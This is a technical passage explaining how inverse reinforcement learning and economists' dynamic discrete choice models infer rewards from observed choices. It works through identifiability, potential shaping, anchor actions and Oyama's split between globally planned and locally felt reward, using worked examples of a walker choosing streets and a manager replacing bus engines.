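# Separating local from global reward in inverse reinforcement learning: what dynamic discrete choice models show

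## Inferring rewards from choices, and the two parts a reward may have

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring the rewards behind the choices that a person or other agent, called the demonstrator, makes over time. Economists call the same task dynamic discrete choice, where "discrete" means that the agent chooses from a short list of actions at each step. In both fields the analyst has a record of situations and actions, such as the turns a taxi driver took or the months in which a mechanic replaced an engine. The record does not include what any action was worth to the demonstrator.

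The economic work goes back largely to *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which extended the theory of one-off choices to choices with later consequences. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the machine-learning version in 2000. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields and find that economists mostly want to predict how people would behave under a new tax or price, while machine-learning researchers mostly want a reward to train a machine with. The largest published application they know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps. Its developers fitted it to 110 million trips, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

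Most of this work assumes that demonstrators plan with their whole reward in mind. But a pedestrian may plan a walk by distance, then reach a corner, see trees along a side street and turn into it. Distance shaped the walk from the first step, whereas the trees affected only one turn. The question is whether observed choices can reveal which part of a reward the demonstrator planned for and which part the demonstrator responded to only when it was encountered.

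### The decision model

Both fields describe the demonstrator with a Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which the future depends on the past only through the present situation. For example, a walker at corner A wants to reach the station at D. One street leads from A to corner B and another to corner C. High Street and Mill Lane both run from B to the station, and one street runs there from C.

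The corners are the states, written s, and the streets leading out of a corner are the actions, written a. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a walker this is always zero or one, because each street leads to a fixed corner, but the mileage on a bus next month is less certain. The reward r(s,a) is the payoff from one action in one state, which economists call flow utility. Suppose the reward is −1 for each street out of A, −2 for each street from B to the station, and −1 for the street from C. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. Analysts usually set it to 1 for short trips, since no reward accrues after the walker reaches the destination. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

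With these numbers, the total reward is −2 for the route through C and −3 for either route through B, so a walker who only maximised reward would go through C every time. Real choices are less consistent. Rust found this in the records of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines of the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. If Zurcher had looked at mileage alone, the best policy would have been to replace every engine once it passed a fixed mileage. He actually replaced engines at mileages ranging from 82,400 to 387,300.

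Rust accounted for the apparent randomness in choices by adding a shock ε(a) to the reward for each action, making the agent's payoff r(s,a) + ε(a). He treated the shock as a variable "observed by the agent but not by the statistician". For example, Zurcher might hear a rattle that was never recorded in the maintenance log. The agent therefore has a reason for choices that look random to the analyst. Rust rejected the alternative of adding a random error to the model's predicted choice. He considered it inconsistent because it describes an agent who plans perfectly and then departs from the plan for no reason.

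Two assumptions make the model workable. The first is conditional independence: every period brings fresh shocks, and today's shocks tell the agent nothing about tomorrow's state or tomorrow's shocks beyond what the observed state already does. Rust called this a strong assumption and tested it on his data. The second is that the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, here with mean zero and scale 1. An agent in this position sees the present shocks, knows only the distribution of later ones, and averages over them when planning. The value V(s) of a state, before the agent has seen the shocks there, then satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

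V(s) = log Σₐ exp{ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

and the agent's choices follow the logit rule:

π(a|s) = exp{ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s) }

The inner sum, Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), is the action's continuation value, the expected value of what follows it. Where the ordinary Bellman equation takes the largest of the terms in braces, the soft version takes the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which exceeds the largest term by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The scale of the shocks determines how soft the choice is. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, when the scale shrinks towards zero, the logit rule puts all its probability on the best action.

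For the walker, V(D) = 0 and V(C) = −1. The two streets at B are equally long, so V(B) = log(e⁻² + e⁻²) = −1.31. This is higher than −2, the reward for either street, because the walker can take whichever street has the better shock that day. At A, the logit rule gives a probability of 42 percent for the street to B and 58 percent for the street to C.

Transport researchers call this kind of model recursive logit. Its states are links or corners, and the trip ends at the destination. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) treats it as a special case of Rust's framework. Suppose there is no discounting and each street leads with certainty to the expected corner. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, derive that the probabilities of the successive turns then multiply to give a whole path probability exp{total reward of the path − V(start)}.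 Choosing corner by corner is therefore equivalent to a single logit choice among complete paths. In the example, the path through C has probability 58 percent and each of the two paths through B has 21 percent. This result requires a network in which the traveller is sure to arrive, and rewards that never make it attractive to walk in circles forever.

### Why both fields use the same equations

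Machine-learning researchers reached the logit rule by a different route. Agents that learn by trial and error tend to settle on one action too early. To prevent this, programmers added a bonus for entropy, H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which measures how spread out a policy is. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this bonus as a practical trick that acquired a theoretical foundation only decades later. Brian Ziebart and colleagues gave a further justification for using entropy in inverse reinforcement learning. Many policies match the demonstrator's average behaviour, such as the average distance walked and number of crossings, and the researchers select the most random of these policies so as to assume nothing beyond those averages.

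A short derivation shows that the two routes give the same value function and choice probabilities. Q(s,a) denotes the term in braces in the soft Bellman equation, which is the reward of an action plus its discounted continuation value. In Rust's model the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The probability that all these sums lie below x is a product of Gumbel distribution functions, one for each action. That product is also a Gumbel distribution function, shifted to log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), so the average payoff from the best action is exactly V(s). A standard integral over the same distributions shows that the agent chooses action a with probability exp Q(s,a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s,a′), which is the logit rule.

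With an entropy bonus instead of shocks, the agent picks probabilities p(a) to maximise Σₐ p(a) Q(s,a) + H(p). Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives Q(s,a) − log p(a) = constant, so p(a) is proportional to exp Q(s,a). Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) again.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states the result as a theorem. If the shocks have mean zero and scale 1 and the entropy bonus has weight 1, the same reward and discount factor produce the same values, policy and distribution of observed trajectories in both models. An observer therefore could not distinguish an agent with private shocks from an agent with a taste for randomness, however much data on states and actions they had. Mai and Jaillet (2020), in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, had earlier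 proved the equivalence for problems without a fixed end, and other researchers already knew it for problems with a fixed end.

Rawat and Rust also explain why the entropy term appears. In Rust's model, the expected shock of an action, given that the agent chose it, equals −log π(a|s). The walker takes a seldom-used street only on days when its shock is large. Averaged over the actions, these expected shocks equal the entropy of the policy. The entropy bonus is therefore the average value of what the agent saw and the analyst did not. At corner B the bonus is log 2, or 0.69, which is the difference between −2 and −1.31.

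Researchers who agree on the equations can still disagree about what they mean. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the randomness of their own behaviour for its own sake. Tran and colleagues say that entropy may represent tastes the analyst cannot observe, the agent's limited precision, or a device the analyst added on purpose, and they warn that each interpretation implies different predictions once the environment changes. With both Rust's shocks and the entropy bonus, however, the agent foresees the variability of its own later choices and includes the value of that variability in V, which bears directly on the split between planned and unplanned reward. Other models leave this out. In the Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning that Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, choices follow a logit rule, but the values in it assume that the agent will always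 take the best action from then on, so each departure from the best action is a mistake the agent did not foresee.

### Three ways to meet a feature of the world

Suppose Mill Lane has a street market on half of all days, at random, and walking through it is worth 1 unit to the walker. The stalls are visible only from B. A walker who has reached B takes Mill Lane with probability 73 percent on a market day and 50 percent on any other day. These probabilities don't depend on what the walker knew before reaching B, because the logit rule there compares two streets that both end at the station. Earlier knowledge can affect only the choice at A.

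Suppose first that the walker checks whether the market is on before setting out. The walker then knows about the market from afar and can include it in the plan, as with distance. On market days, V(B) rises to −0.69 and the walker takes the street to B with probability 58 percent. On other days, V(B) remains −1.31 and the probability remains 42 percent.

A walker who knows only that the market comes on half of all days averages over the two possibilities. Taking the street to B now leads, with equal chances, to a corner worth −0.69 or one worth −1.31, so the continuation value is −1.00 and the probability of heading for B is 50 percent every day. Rust's agent handles shocks the same way, as do the drivers in *Modeling Route Choice with Real-Time Information* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2020), who learn the state of the roads as they travel. In that paper's example, a traveller drives along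 one link and then picks one of two others. The first takes either three periods or two, with equal chances, and the second always takes two. The traveller cannot see the delay in advance, so the value of setting out is the cost of the opening link plus half the value of arriving under each set of conditions.

The remaining possibility is a walker who doesn't know about the market or expect anything like it. This walker values B at −1.31 every day, heads there 42 percent of the time, and turns into Mill Lane even on market days.

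| What the walker knows at A | A to B, market day | A to B, other day | Mill Lane from B, market day | Mill Lane from B, other day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the market is there today | 58% | 42% | 73% | 50% |
| That it is there on half of all days | 50% | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| Nothing, and expects no market | 42% | 42% | 73% | 50% |

### Global and local reward

Local reward means the payoff from a feature that the agent meets on arrival and has not allowed for at all, as in the bottom row of the table. Global reward is the part that the agent takes into account from anywhere. Writing g for the global and l for the local part, the total is r(s,a) = g(s,a) + l(s,a), a decomposition that Oyama (2023), in *Global path preference and local response*, introduced for pedestrians. The global value function V uses g alone:

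V(s) = log Σₐ exp{ g(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

while the choice in front of the agent depends on both parts:

π(a|s) is proportional to exp{ g(s,a) + l(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) }

All three ways of handling a feature appear in these two lines. The agent knows g in advance, averages over the shocks (which produces the logarithm and the exponentials), and leaves l out of V. Machine-learning researchers also use "local" and "global" in other senses that don't apply here, such as one agent's payoff versus its whole team's.

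Defined like this, the word "local" combines a claim about information, that the agent cannot perceive the feature from a distance, with a claim about expectations, that the agent plans as if the feature did not exist. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. Somebody who has walked to the same station for ten years cannot see Mill Lane from A either, but surely knows about the market. Conversely, a person who knows that a street has trees but does not think of them when choosing a route will behave exactly like a person who did not know, and the equations leave the trees out of planning in both cases without representing the reason.

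How strict the assumption about expectations is depends on the setting. If an agent expects the same fixed bonus at every future step, whichever way it goes, and the problem continues forever with discounting, the bonus raises all continuation values equally and changes no choice. A non-zero average shock has the same effect in Kang's version of Rust's model. The assumption there requires only that the agent does not expect more in one direction than in another. It is stricter for a trip that ends at a destination, because a bonus for every street would make routes with more streets look better.

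Whether a feature is local can also change over time. Como, Savla and colleagues (2011), in *Stability Analysis of Transportation Networks with Multiscale Driver Decisions*, modelled drivers who have slowly changing preferences among whole routes and who also react to the congestion they see at each junction. The preferences change over days or weeks as drivers gather experience, talk to one another and follow the news. A driver surprised by a traffic jam on Monday may be planning for it by the end of the month. Whether a reward is local therefore depends on the agent and the time, and researchers have to establish it from data.

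The walkers in the table show why that is hard. Suppose the walker who allows for the market on average also dislikes the street from A to B, so that walking it lowers the reward by 1.31 units instead of 1. The probability of heading for B then falls from 50 percent to 42 percent, on market days and other days alike, and the choices at B stay the same. This walker now chooses with the same probabilities, at every corner and on every day, as the walker who has never heard of the market.

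## Proofs of what choice probabilities reveal about an ordinary reward

Two different walkers can make the same choices even if neither ever encounters a surprise. The proofs therefore start with the ordinary case, in which the demonstrator plans with the whole reward in mind and the local part l is zero. The analyst has unlimited data and knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ, which choices alone do not reveal. A reward is identified if it is the only one consistent with the choice probabilities and the stated assumptions.

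*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates this question from the earlier statistical step of estimating the policy π and the transition probabilities P. As the record grows, the share of visits to state s on which the agent took action a converges to π(a|s), and the analyst can estimate P by counting transitions in the same way. Counting works if every state keeps recurring. Under the logit rule every action has a positive probability, so it is enough that each state can be reached from every other. Once the analyst has π and P, finding the rewards that fit them is algebra.

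### Log odds and the missing level

The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller supplied the first step in 1993. Q(s,a), the reward of an action plus its discounted continuation value, is also called the choice-specific value. Under the logit rule, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Subtracting the same expression for another action b removes V(s):

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

By the Hotz–Miller inversion, the log odds of two actions equal the difference between their choice-specific values. At corner A, the walker chooses the two actions with probabilities of about 42 and 58 percent. The log of their ratio, before rounding, is −0.31, which matches the difference between the choice-specific values of −2.31 and −2. The analyst can recover only this difference, because adding 10 to both values would not change the walker's choices. The same is true separately at every other corner.

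The step works for any known, continuous distribution of shocks, not only the Gumbel. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2013) uses this more general version, in which the gap V(s) − Q(s,a) depends only on the choice probabilities in state s. With mean-zero shocks, the gap is what the agent would lose on average by committing to action a before seeing the shocks. For Gumbel shocks it equals −log π(a|s), so the loss is small for an action the agent usually chooses and grows as the action becomes rarer.

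Without shocks, the data would reveal even less about the reward, because an agent who always takes the best action shows only which action is best, not by how much. Cao and colleagues point out that a constant reward would then fit any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

### Potential shaping

The missing level in Q carries over to the reward. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

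r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)

Ng and colleagues studied this change in 1999 for agents without shocks and called it potential-based shaping. For the walker, set Φ(B) = 1 and Φ = 0 at the other corners. The reward on each street out of B then rises from −2 to −1, and the reward on the street into B falls from −1 to −2. Both routes through B still have a total reward of −3, so the walker has no reason to change route. On a longer path with discounting, the amount subtracted on entering each state cancels the amount added on leaving it, so every path from the same starting state gains the same amount, Φ of that state.

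Kang gives a short proof for the soft Bellman equation. Guess that the new choice-specific values are Q(s,a) + Φ(s). Adding a constant to every term inside a log-sum of exponentials adds the same constant to the result, so the value of each state rises from V(s) to V(s) + Φ(s). The new reward plus the new discounted continuation value is then

r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

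which confirms the guess. No other solution exists, because with γ below 1 each application of the soft Bellman equation brings any two candidate solutions closer together. In the logit rule, the factor exp Φ(s) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the policy is unchanged.

A mistake about the level of Q leads to a reward error of the same form. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the estimate of Q is too high by φ(s) in each state, the estimated reward is wrong by φ(s) minus the discounted expectation of φ in the next state. The reward error therefore varies by action as well as by state, even though φ depends only on the state.

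### One reward for every value function

Shaping produces many rewards that fit. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues gives all of them. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, any γ below 1, and any function v of the state, chosen freely. Exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

At most one such reward exists, because the formula is the logit rule solved for r. We still need to show that v is this reward's value function. Substituting the reward into the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation gives log Σₐ π(a|s) exp v(s). This equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to one, so v solves the equation.

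Cao and colleagues then show that v is the only solution. Let d(s) be the difference between a second solution and v. The equation implies that exp d(s) is an average, over actions, of exp(γ E[d(s′)]), where s′ is the next state. In the state where d is smallest, this gives min d ≥ γ min d, which is possible only if min d ≥ 0. The same argument in the state where d is largest gives max d ≤ 0, so d is zero everywhere.

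The walker's trip has no discounting, but it always ends at D, where the value is zero, and working backwards from D gives the same result. Each reward column below reproduces the walker's choices exactly.

| Street | Probability | Original reward | One unit moved at B | Log of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 42% | −1 | −2 | −0.86 |
| A to C | 58% | −1 | −1 | −0.55 |
| B to D, High Street | 50% | −2 | −1 | −0.69 |
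| B to D, Mill Lane | 50% | −2 | −1 | −0.69 |
| C to D | 100% | −1 | −1 | 0 |

With |S| states and |A| actions in each, the reward consists of |S||A| numbers. The policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The remaining |S| numbers are free. They are the values v(s), one for each state. The walker has five streets and two independent probabilities, one at A and one at B, which leaves the values of A, B and C free.

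Choice probabilities therefore leave 1/|A| of the reward's unknowns undetermined, which is half of them for a manager who either keeps or replaces an engine. Collecting more data does not reduce this share, and neither does recording mileage more finely, because each new state adds its own free number. In a problem that continues forever, one of the |S| free numbers is harmless because it only adds the same constant to every reward.

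The theorem also shows that shaping is the only source of ambiguity. If two rewards fit the same policy and have value functions v₁ and v₂, subtracting one formula from the other leaves a shaping term with Φ = v₁ − v₂. This is not true for agents without shocks, because making an unused action slightly worse would also leave their behaviour unchanged, and that change is not in general a shaping term. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identification results from finite to continuous states and actions. Cao and colleagues find the same ambiguity in problems with a fixed end, where v may differ from period to period and only its final value is given.

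Researchers disagree about who proved what. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) are usually credited with working out how far choice probabilities leave the reward undetermined. They state in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that they derived the "exact degree of underidentification", both for independent shocks and for a case with lasting differences between people. Kang credits them with proving both that shaping leaves behaviour unchanged and that nothing else does. Arcidiacono and Miller instead credit the proof that shaping leaves behaviour unchanged to Rust, who showed in 1994 that the solution of a stationary problem stays the same under a broad class of changes to the reward. They also read Magnac and Thesmar's positive result, on when the reward is identified, as covering only two periods, with the continuation value of one action fixed by assumption, and say that their own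 later work extended it to longer horizons. Cao and colleagues' theorem fully describes the rewards that fit in the infinite-horizon problem with an entropy bonus.

### The log of the policy as a reward

Setting v to zero in every state gives the last column of the table, r(s,a) = log π(a|s). An analyst can write down this "reward" without knowing anything about the streets, and it fits the choice probabilities exactly. Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator. This "reward" equals the true reward plus the discounted continuation value minus V(s), so it mixes what the walker gets now with what the walker expects later.

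In the table, the street from C to the station appears to have a reward of 0, because a walker at C has no alternative. High Street and Mill Lane each appear to have a reward of −0.69, which is −log 2 and does not depend on their length. The totals for whole routes are still informative, because the total for the route through C is 1 unit higher than for each route through B, as it is under the original reward.

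This reward makes every state worth zero, so an agent with the same reward that ignored the future entirely (γ = 0) would make the same choices. Without a restriction on the reward, then, choice probabilities cannot show that a demonstrator plans. This matters because dividing reward into global and local parts presupposes that the analyst can tell a payoff received now from one expected later.

Cao and colleagues argue that a common form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes this choice implicitly. It assumes that the probability of a path rises with the sum of its one-step rewards. Comparing it with their own model, they find that it amounts to treating the value function as constant, as if the demonstrator were myopic. Their criticism applies to the one-step reading of the path formula, where π(a|s) is proportional to exp r(s,a). In the recursive logit model of the walker,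 however, the same formula holds for a traveller who plans ahead.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if an analyst allows any log-policy as a reward, searching over such rewards with a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to fitting the policy directly to the data, which machine-learning researchers call behavioural cloning. The log-policy ranks policies correctly as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same, but it does not reveal what the demonstrator wanted.

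### Fixing the reward with an anchor action

Since |S| numbers are missing, |S| further pieces of information will identify the reward. These traditionally come from an anchor action, whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. The anchor is often "do nothing", with a reward of zero. Here a₀ denotes the anchor, which may differ from state to state, and c(s) denotes its known reward. Kang credits the derivation to Magnac and Thesmar and presents it in three steps.

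The Hotz–Miller inversion comes first. It gives Q(s,a) for every action once Q(s,a₀) is known.

The second step finds the value function. The logit rule for the anchor is Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀|s). By definition, Q(s,a₀) is also the anchor's reward plus its discounted continuation value. Setting the two expressions equal gives

V(s) = c(s) − log π(a₀|s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a₀) V(s′)

Every term in this equation except V comes from the data or the assumption. Across states, this gives a linear system with one equation and one unknown per state, which has a single solution when γ is below 1. That solution is the value of taking the anchor action forever and receiving c(s) − log π(a₀|s) at each step, where −log π(a₀|s) compensates for the loss from committing to the anchor in advance. The actual agent never has to behave this way, but the anchor must have a reasonable chance of being chosen in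 every state, or −log π(a₀|s) becomes very large and hard to estimate.

The last step puts V into the formula from Theorem 1. If the anchor's reward is zero, the result simplifies to

r(s,a) = log[π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)] + γ Σₛ′ [P(s′|s,a₀) − P(s′|s,a)] V(s′)

The first term would be the whole answer for a one-off choice. The second corrects for the two actions leading to different states. An action that people choose often because it leads to a good state gets a lower reward than its popularity suggests.

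For example, a manager can keep or replace an engine. Replacement gives a low-mileage engine next period, and keeping gives a high-mileage one. The manager replaces 5 percent of low-mileage engines and 50 percent of high-mileage engines, and γ is 0.9. Replacement is the anchor, with a reward of zero. The equation for low mileage is V = −log 0.05 + 0.9V, so V = 29.96. For high mileage, V = −log 0.5 + 0.9 × 29.96 = 27.65. The last step gives a reward of 5.02 for keeping a low-mileage engine and 2.07 for keeping a high-mileage one.

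Geng and colleagues brought the method to machine learning, for problems with too many states to list. They fit a neural network to the policy, find the value of the anchor action by repeated regression on the data where the agent took it, and then recover the other rewards. They prove that the method recovers the true reward uniquely if the transition probabilities are known and the policy is identified from the data. They applied it to airlines deciding whether to enter a market, with staying out as the anchor.

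### Whether the anchor is a harmless convention

Kang writes that the anchor is "a *normalization*, not a restriction". In his view, it fixes the location of the reward without limiting which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" because, if it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the model fits the choices perfectly, and predictions for a changed environment may be wrong too.

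They agree on the mathematics. Arcidiacono and Miller prove that an analyst can pick any action in each state, give it any reward, and adjust the other rewards so that behaviour stays the same. Choice data therefore cannot contradict an anchor, which supports Kang's description, but they cannot support an anchor either.

In the engine example, suppose that replacing a high-mileage engine is really worth −2, perhaps because the old one has less resale value, while replacing a low-mileage engine is still worth 0. The same observed choices now imply different rewards for keeping an engine. The last row of the table gives a prediction for a more durable engine, which stays at low mileage half the time when the manager keeps it.

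| | Replacement worth 0 at any mileage | Replacement worth 0 at low and −2 at high mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping a low-mileage engine | 5.02 | 6.82 |
| Reward for keeping a high-mileage engine | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| High-mileage engines replaced, observed | 50% | 50% |
| High-mileage engines replaced, durable model | 70% | 82% |

Wear reduces the reward for keeping an engine by 2.94 units with the first anchor and by 4.94 with the second. If replacement had instead cost 5 units at every mileage, every reward would have fallen by 5, and both the effect of wear and the prediction would have stayed the same. An error in the anchor is therefore harmful only if it varies from state to state.

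In a sequence of choices, the anchor sets one action's reward to zero in every state. This also fixes how the states compare with each other, which is often what the analyst wants to learn. Calling the anchor a normalisation probably seems natural because in a one-off choice only the differences between options matter, so setting one option to zero loses nothing. Rawat and Rust have the stronger argument whenever the analyst wants to know the reward itself. Kang's description is adequate for questions whose answer is the same for every reward that fits the choice probabilities.

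Some anchors are much easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe Lee and colleagues' model of people reading serial fiction, who can stop at any episode. A reader who stops gets nothing more from the story, now or later, so a reward of zero for stopping is plausible, and the value of having stopped is zero too. The walker cannot choose to stand still, and every street has a length, so an anchor would require knowing in advance what one street at each corner is worth. An analyst who set one street to zero at each corner would be assuming part of the answer, especially if trees or shops make some corners better than others.

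### Fixing an average instead of one action

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, replace the single known action with a known average. The analyst chooses a reference policy ν, which gives each action a weight in each state, and assumes that the reward averaged with those weights equals a known number c(s), often zero. Averaging the formula from Theorem 1 in the same way gives

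V(s) = c(s) − Σₐ ν(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σₐ ν(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

This is the anchor equation with a weighted average over actions in place of the anchor. It again has one solution, and V determines the reward. Putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor method, and equal weights make the rewards in each state sum to zero.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns the same idea into a practical procedure. According to the paper, an anchor is awkward when actions are continuous, when the agent seldom takes the anchor action, or when no action is an obvious reference. The procedure estimates the policy with any classification method and then solves the equation by regression. In experiments it recovered rewards more accurately than the method of Geng and colleagues, and it remained accurate as the number of actions grew.

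Assuming an average reward for each state needs as much justification as assuming an anchor, since it also sets |S| numbers that don't come from the data. In the walker example, suppose the rewards of the streets out of each corner are assumed to average zero. High Street, Mill Lane and the street from C then all have a reward of zero, while the street from A to B gets −0.5 and the street from A to C gets +0.5. These rewards fit the choices exactly, but they assign the whole disadvantage of the longer route to the street from A to B, even though the extra length is beyond B.

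The assumption is more convincing when the average comes from measurement. Suppose a hospital recorded patients' conditions and outcomes but not their treatments. If the doctors there chose treatments as the doctors under study do, and if the outcome measures the reward the doctors cared about, then the average outcome for each condition is the average reward the method needs. The second requirement is strong, since a doctor may also care about cost, effort or the patient's comfort. The 2025 paper combined choice data with outcome data of this kind in a simulated problem with 20 actions and found that the outcome data improved the recovered rewards.

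### Records that end before the agent's horizon

So far the analyst has been able to see everything that matters for the agent's plans, either because the problem is the same in every period or because the record runs to the end. In many cases neither condition holds. A survey may follow workers only from age 30 to 40, while the workers plan for retirement and their circumstances change as they age. Economists call such a record a short panel.

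Arcidiacono and Miller show that an anchor is then not enough to recover the rewards. The steps above recover V from later choice probabilities, which are missing after the final survey. A worker who takes a training course at 39 may enjoy training or may expect better pay at 45. The recovered rewards therefore depend on the unknown value of each state the worker could be in at 41.

Their Theorem 4 bounds how many quantities remain undetermined. Even if the anchor's reward is zero in every state and period, this number can be as high as the number of states the agent can reach just after the record ends, minus one. One is subtracted because raising all the final values equally changes no choice. If the workers could have any of 20 levels of experience at 41, up to 19 quantities remain undetermined.

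Setting all the final values to zero, which treats age 40 as the end of life, has a drawback that Arcidiacono and Miller call "crippling". The final values result from the worker's own later decisions, so every estimated reward would depend on an arbitrary assumption about those decisions, and the estimates would change if the survey ran for another year.

For some problems there is a better solution, which they call finite dependence. Two different actions today may lead to the same situation a few periods later if suitable actions follow them. A manager who keeps an engine now and replaces it next period ends up with the same new engine as one who replaces it in both periods. Whatever happens after that is worth the same to both, so it cancels when the analyst compares keeping with replacing. With replacement as the anchor at zero, the reward for keeping a low-mileage engine in the earlier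 example needs only the choice probabilities of this period and the next:

log(0.95/0.05) + 0.9 × [−log 0.05 + log 0.5] = 5.02

This agrees with the earlier answer, which took the whole future into account.

The later actions in such a comparison can be ones that nobody would take. In one of Arcidiacono and Miller's examples, people either stay at home or apply for a temporary job, and the chance of getting one changes over time. Applying today and staying at home tomorrow gives some chance of gaining experience. To match it, a person who stays at home today must apply tomorrow with a weight equal to today's chance of success divided by tomorrow's. If jobs are becoming scarcer, that weight is greater than one, so it cannot be a probability. The algebra still works because the analyst uses the weights only to make the later terms cancel.

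Finite dependence leaves the rewards in the last periods of the record undetermined, and it works only with particular anchors. In the engine example, the analyst has to fix the reward for replacing an engine near the end of the record, even if there is better outside evidence about the reward for keeping one. For a trip through a city, the difficulty depends on where the record stops. A complete trace ends at the destination, where the remaining value is zero. If the trace breaks off halfway, the value of each possible next corner is unknown, and a turn near the break could reflect either the street itself or what the walker expected to find beyond it.

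## What happens when part of the reward is felt only on the spot

The anchor methods assume that the demonstrator planned with the whole reward. If the local part l can be nonzero, the same choice probabilities have to determine two rewards instead of one.

### Oyama's model

Oyama wrote the model for people moving through a street network. The state is the street the traveller is on, and an action is the choice of the next street. At the end of a street, the traveller sees the streets leading out of the junction and responds to their local rewards. The equations don't require the traveller to be a person. *Global-Local Path Choice Model* (2024), Shibaura Institute of Technology's announcement of the published version, suggests using the model for animals too.

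The global value function V comes from g alone, as set out earlier. If g were the whole reward, the traveller would follow the ordinary logit rule. The letter q denotes the resulting policy:

q(a|s) = exp{ g(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s) }

On arrival, the local reward of each street in view multiplies q(a|s) by exp l(s,a). After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, the observed policy is

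π(a|s) = q(a|s) exp l(s,a) / Σ_b q(b|s) exp l(s,b)

The policy q is how the traveller expects to choose at a junction when planning from a distance, and π is how the traveller chooses on arrival. A local reward of log 2 on one street doubles the odds of taking it over one with no local reward, but does not affect choices at earlier junctions.

Oyama's general version has separate scales for planning (μ_G) and for choosing (μ). V becomes (1/μ_G) log Σₐ exp{ μ_G [ g(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] }, and the choice rule multiplies the sum of g, l and the discounted continuation value by μ. When μ_G is very large, the traveller plans as if every later choice will be the best one, but still chooses with some randomness at each junction. Both scales are 1 below unless stated otherwise.

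Oyama illustrates the model with five routes to one destination. An unexpected event, such as a traffic jam, adds travel time to some streets. Travellers either hear about it before leaving or discover it when they reach the affected streets.

| Route | No event | Event known before departure | Event seen only on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 52% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 3% | 4% |
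| 4 | 7% | 7% | 16% |
| 5 | 7% | 19% | 43% |

Routes 1 and 2 start on one street, and the other three routes start on another. When there is no event, 37 percent of travellers take the first street, which is the combined share of routes 1 and 2. Advance warning of the delay raises this to 71 percent. When travellers see the delay only on the way, it stays at 37 percent because they leave with the same plan as on a normal day.

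Routes 1 and 5 are equally popular among informed travellers, so they must have the same total reward. Among uninformed travellers, route 5 is more than four times as popular as route 1. Most of these travellers have already set off towards routes 3, 4 and 5 when they see the delay, and route 5 is the best one still open to them. With a local reward, a route's total reward no longer determines how often people take it.

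### A network with two junctions

In a smaller network, where the algebra is easy to check, one street leads from the first junction to junction A and another to junction B. Two streets, x and y, lead from A to the destination, and a single street leads there from B. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and the global reward of every street is zero. The only local reward comes from trees on street x, which are worth log 3 (about 1.10) and which the traveller can see only from A.

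The traveller plans as if x and y were alike, so V(A) = log(1 + 1) = log 2, while V(B) = 0. The traveller therefore heads for A with probability 2/3, because A offers a choice of two streets. At A, the trees make the odds of x against y three to one, so the traveller takes x with probability 3/4.

A traveller who knew about the trees and planned for them would have V(A) = log(3 + 1) = log 4. This traveller would head for A with probability 4/5 and then take x with probability 3/4, as before. An analyst who knew that the only reward in the network was on x could therefore tell the two travellers apart by their choices at the first junction, but in general the analyst doesn't know this.

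### Every global reward fits every policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for π and rearranging gives the local reward:

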